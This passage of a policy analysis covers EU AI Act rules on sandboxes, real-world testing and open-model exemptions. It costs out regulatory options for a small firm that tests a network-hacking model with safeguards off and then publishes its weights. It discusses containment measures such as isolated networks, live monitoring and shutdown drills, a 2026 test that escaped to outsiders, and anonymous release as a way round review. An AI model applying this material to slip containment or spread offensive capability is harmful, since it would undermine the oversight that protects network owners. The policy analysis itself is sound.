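Sandboxes combine provisional permission with public supervision. But the Act doesn't require them to provide an isolated network or a cyber range, so they may not suit dangerous hacking tests.

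Other rules cover real-world tests of "high-risk" AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, outside a sandbox. The company must send the national authority a test plan. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the company may go ahead, unless national law requires explicit approval. The company generally needs the participants' informed consent and must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. A test can last six months and can be extended once for six more.

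The 2026 amendments opened this route to more AI systems in regulated products, such as medical devices. They also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the type. The conditions for real-world testing don't require a minimum size or a track record. But a general hacking model on a company's private test network would not normally count as a high-risk system, so these rules would not cover the kind of test that reached outsiders in 2026.

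The Act also exempts some open-source developers from having to prepare technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on their general-purpose models. To qualify, they must release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights, architecture and information on how to use it. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

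The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with fewer operations, based on criteria such as its capabilities. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft, whether or not it plans to publish the weights. These rules resemble hazard-based duties, with training compute as the main measure of hazard, but developers don't need approval before they publish. The 2026 amendments left the exemption unchanged. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026.

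### A 20-person company with a hacking model

Suppose a security company with 20 employees fine-tunes an open-weight model to find flaws in computer networks. It wants to test the model with the safeguards off and then publish the weights so that small businesses can check their own systems. The example assumes that:

- each employee costs $200,000 a year, so the payroll is $4 million a year or about $333,000 a month;
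- the original model took 10^25 operations to train, and the fine-tuning takes 10^23;
- a quarter of the staff have nothing useful to do while the company waits for a decision, which costs about $83,000 a month.

Current law would probably let the company start without anyone's permission in either the United States or Europe. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and this company uses 1%.

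Running the tests would be cheap. AISI put the cost of a long attempt at one of its cyber ranges at roughly $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.5. At those prices, 100 attempts would cost between $4,600 and $8,500. The table leaves out this expense, and all the costs and waiting times in it are assumptions.

| Design | What the company must show | Direct cost | Wait for a decision or a place | Total with lost staff time |
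|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard-based duties | Isolated network, live monitoring, shutdown drill | $150,000 | 1 month | $233,000 |
| Provisional permission | The same, then three months of limited tests without a serious incident | $175,000 | 1 month | $258,000 |
| Approved host | Staff identities and a test plan | $50,000 | 6 weeks | $175,000 |
| Public facility | Staff identities and a test plan | Nothing | 6 months | $500,000 |
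| Review before publication | How dangerous the model becomes without safeguards, compared with published models | $100,000 | 2 months | $267,000 |

Under hazard-based duties, building the isolated network takes two engineers three months and costs $100,000. Equipment and an outside check that nothing inside can reach the internet cost another $50,000. Provisional permission adds $25,000 for a half-time supervisor during the three months of limited tests. The host charges $50,000, the same as each developer paid in the earlier example of 40 firms sharing a site. The public facility is free but handles two projects a month and has 12 waiting.

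The free facility costs the most because of the wait. If the government cut the queue to one month, the cost would fall to $83,000, making it the cheapest choice. A firm deadline can therefore help a newcomer more than a fee waiver, unless the newcomer's staff have plenty of other work.

The company needs one of the first four arrangements for its tests and, if the law requires it, the review before publication. With these figures, the cheapest combination is the approved host and the review. Together they cost about $442,000, or 11% of the annual payroll, and involve three and a half months of waiting. A start-up with investors could probably afford this if it knew the requirements in advance. A university group or a few volunteers probably could not, so the government might have to pay for their reviews.

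The review's outcome would depend on what people can already download. If the company's model hacks no better than Kimi K3, even after reviewers try to improve it, withholding it would protect almost nobody. If it can take over networks that no published model can, the reviewers could let the company offer it to verified customers through its own servers and reconsider after three months. The company could still earn money, and defenders would have time to fix flaws. But the company would have to pay for the servers, and customers who can't send their data to them would have to wait.

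The company could also ignore the rules and publish the weights anonymously in an afternoon. Any fine would come after copies had spread, so a review can work only for developers that a court can reach or that want to operate legally. More of them are likely to comply if the review is quick and its criteria are public.
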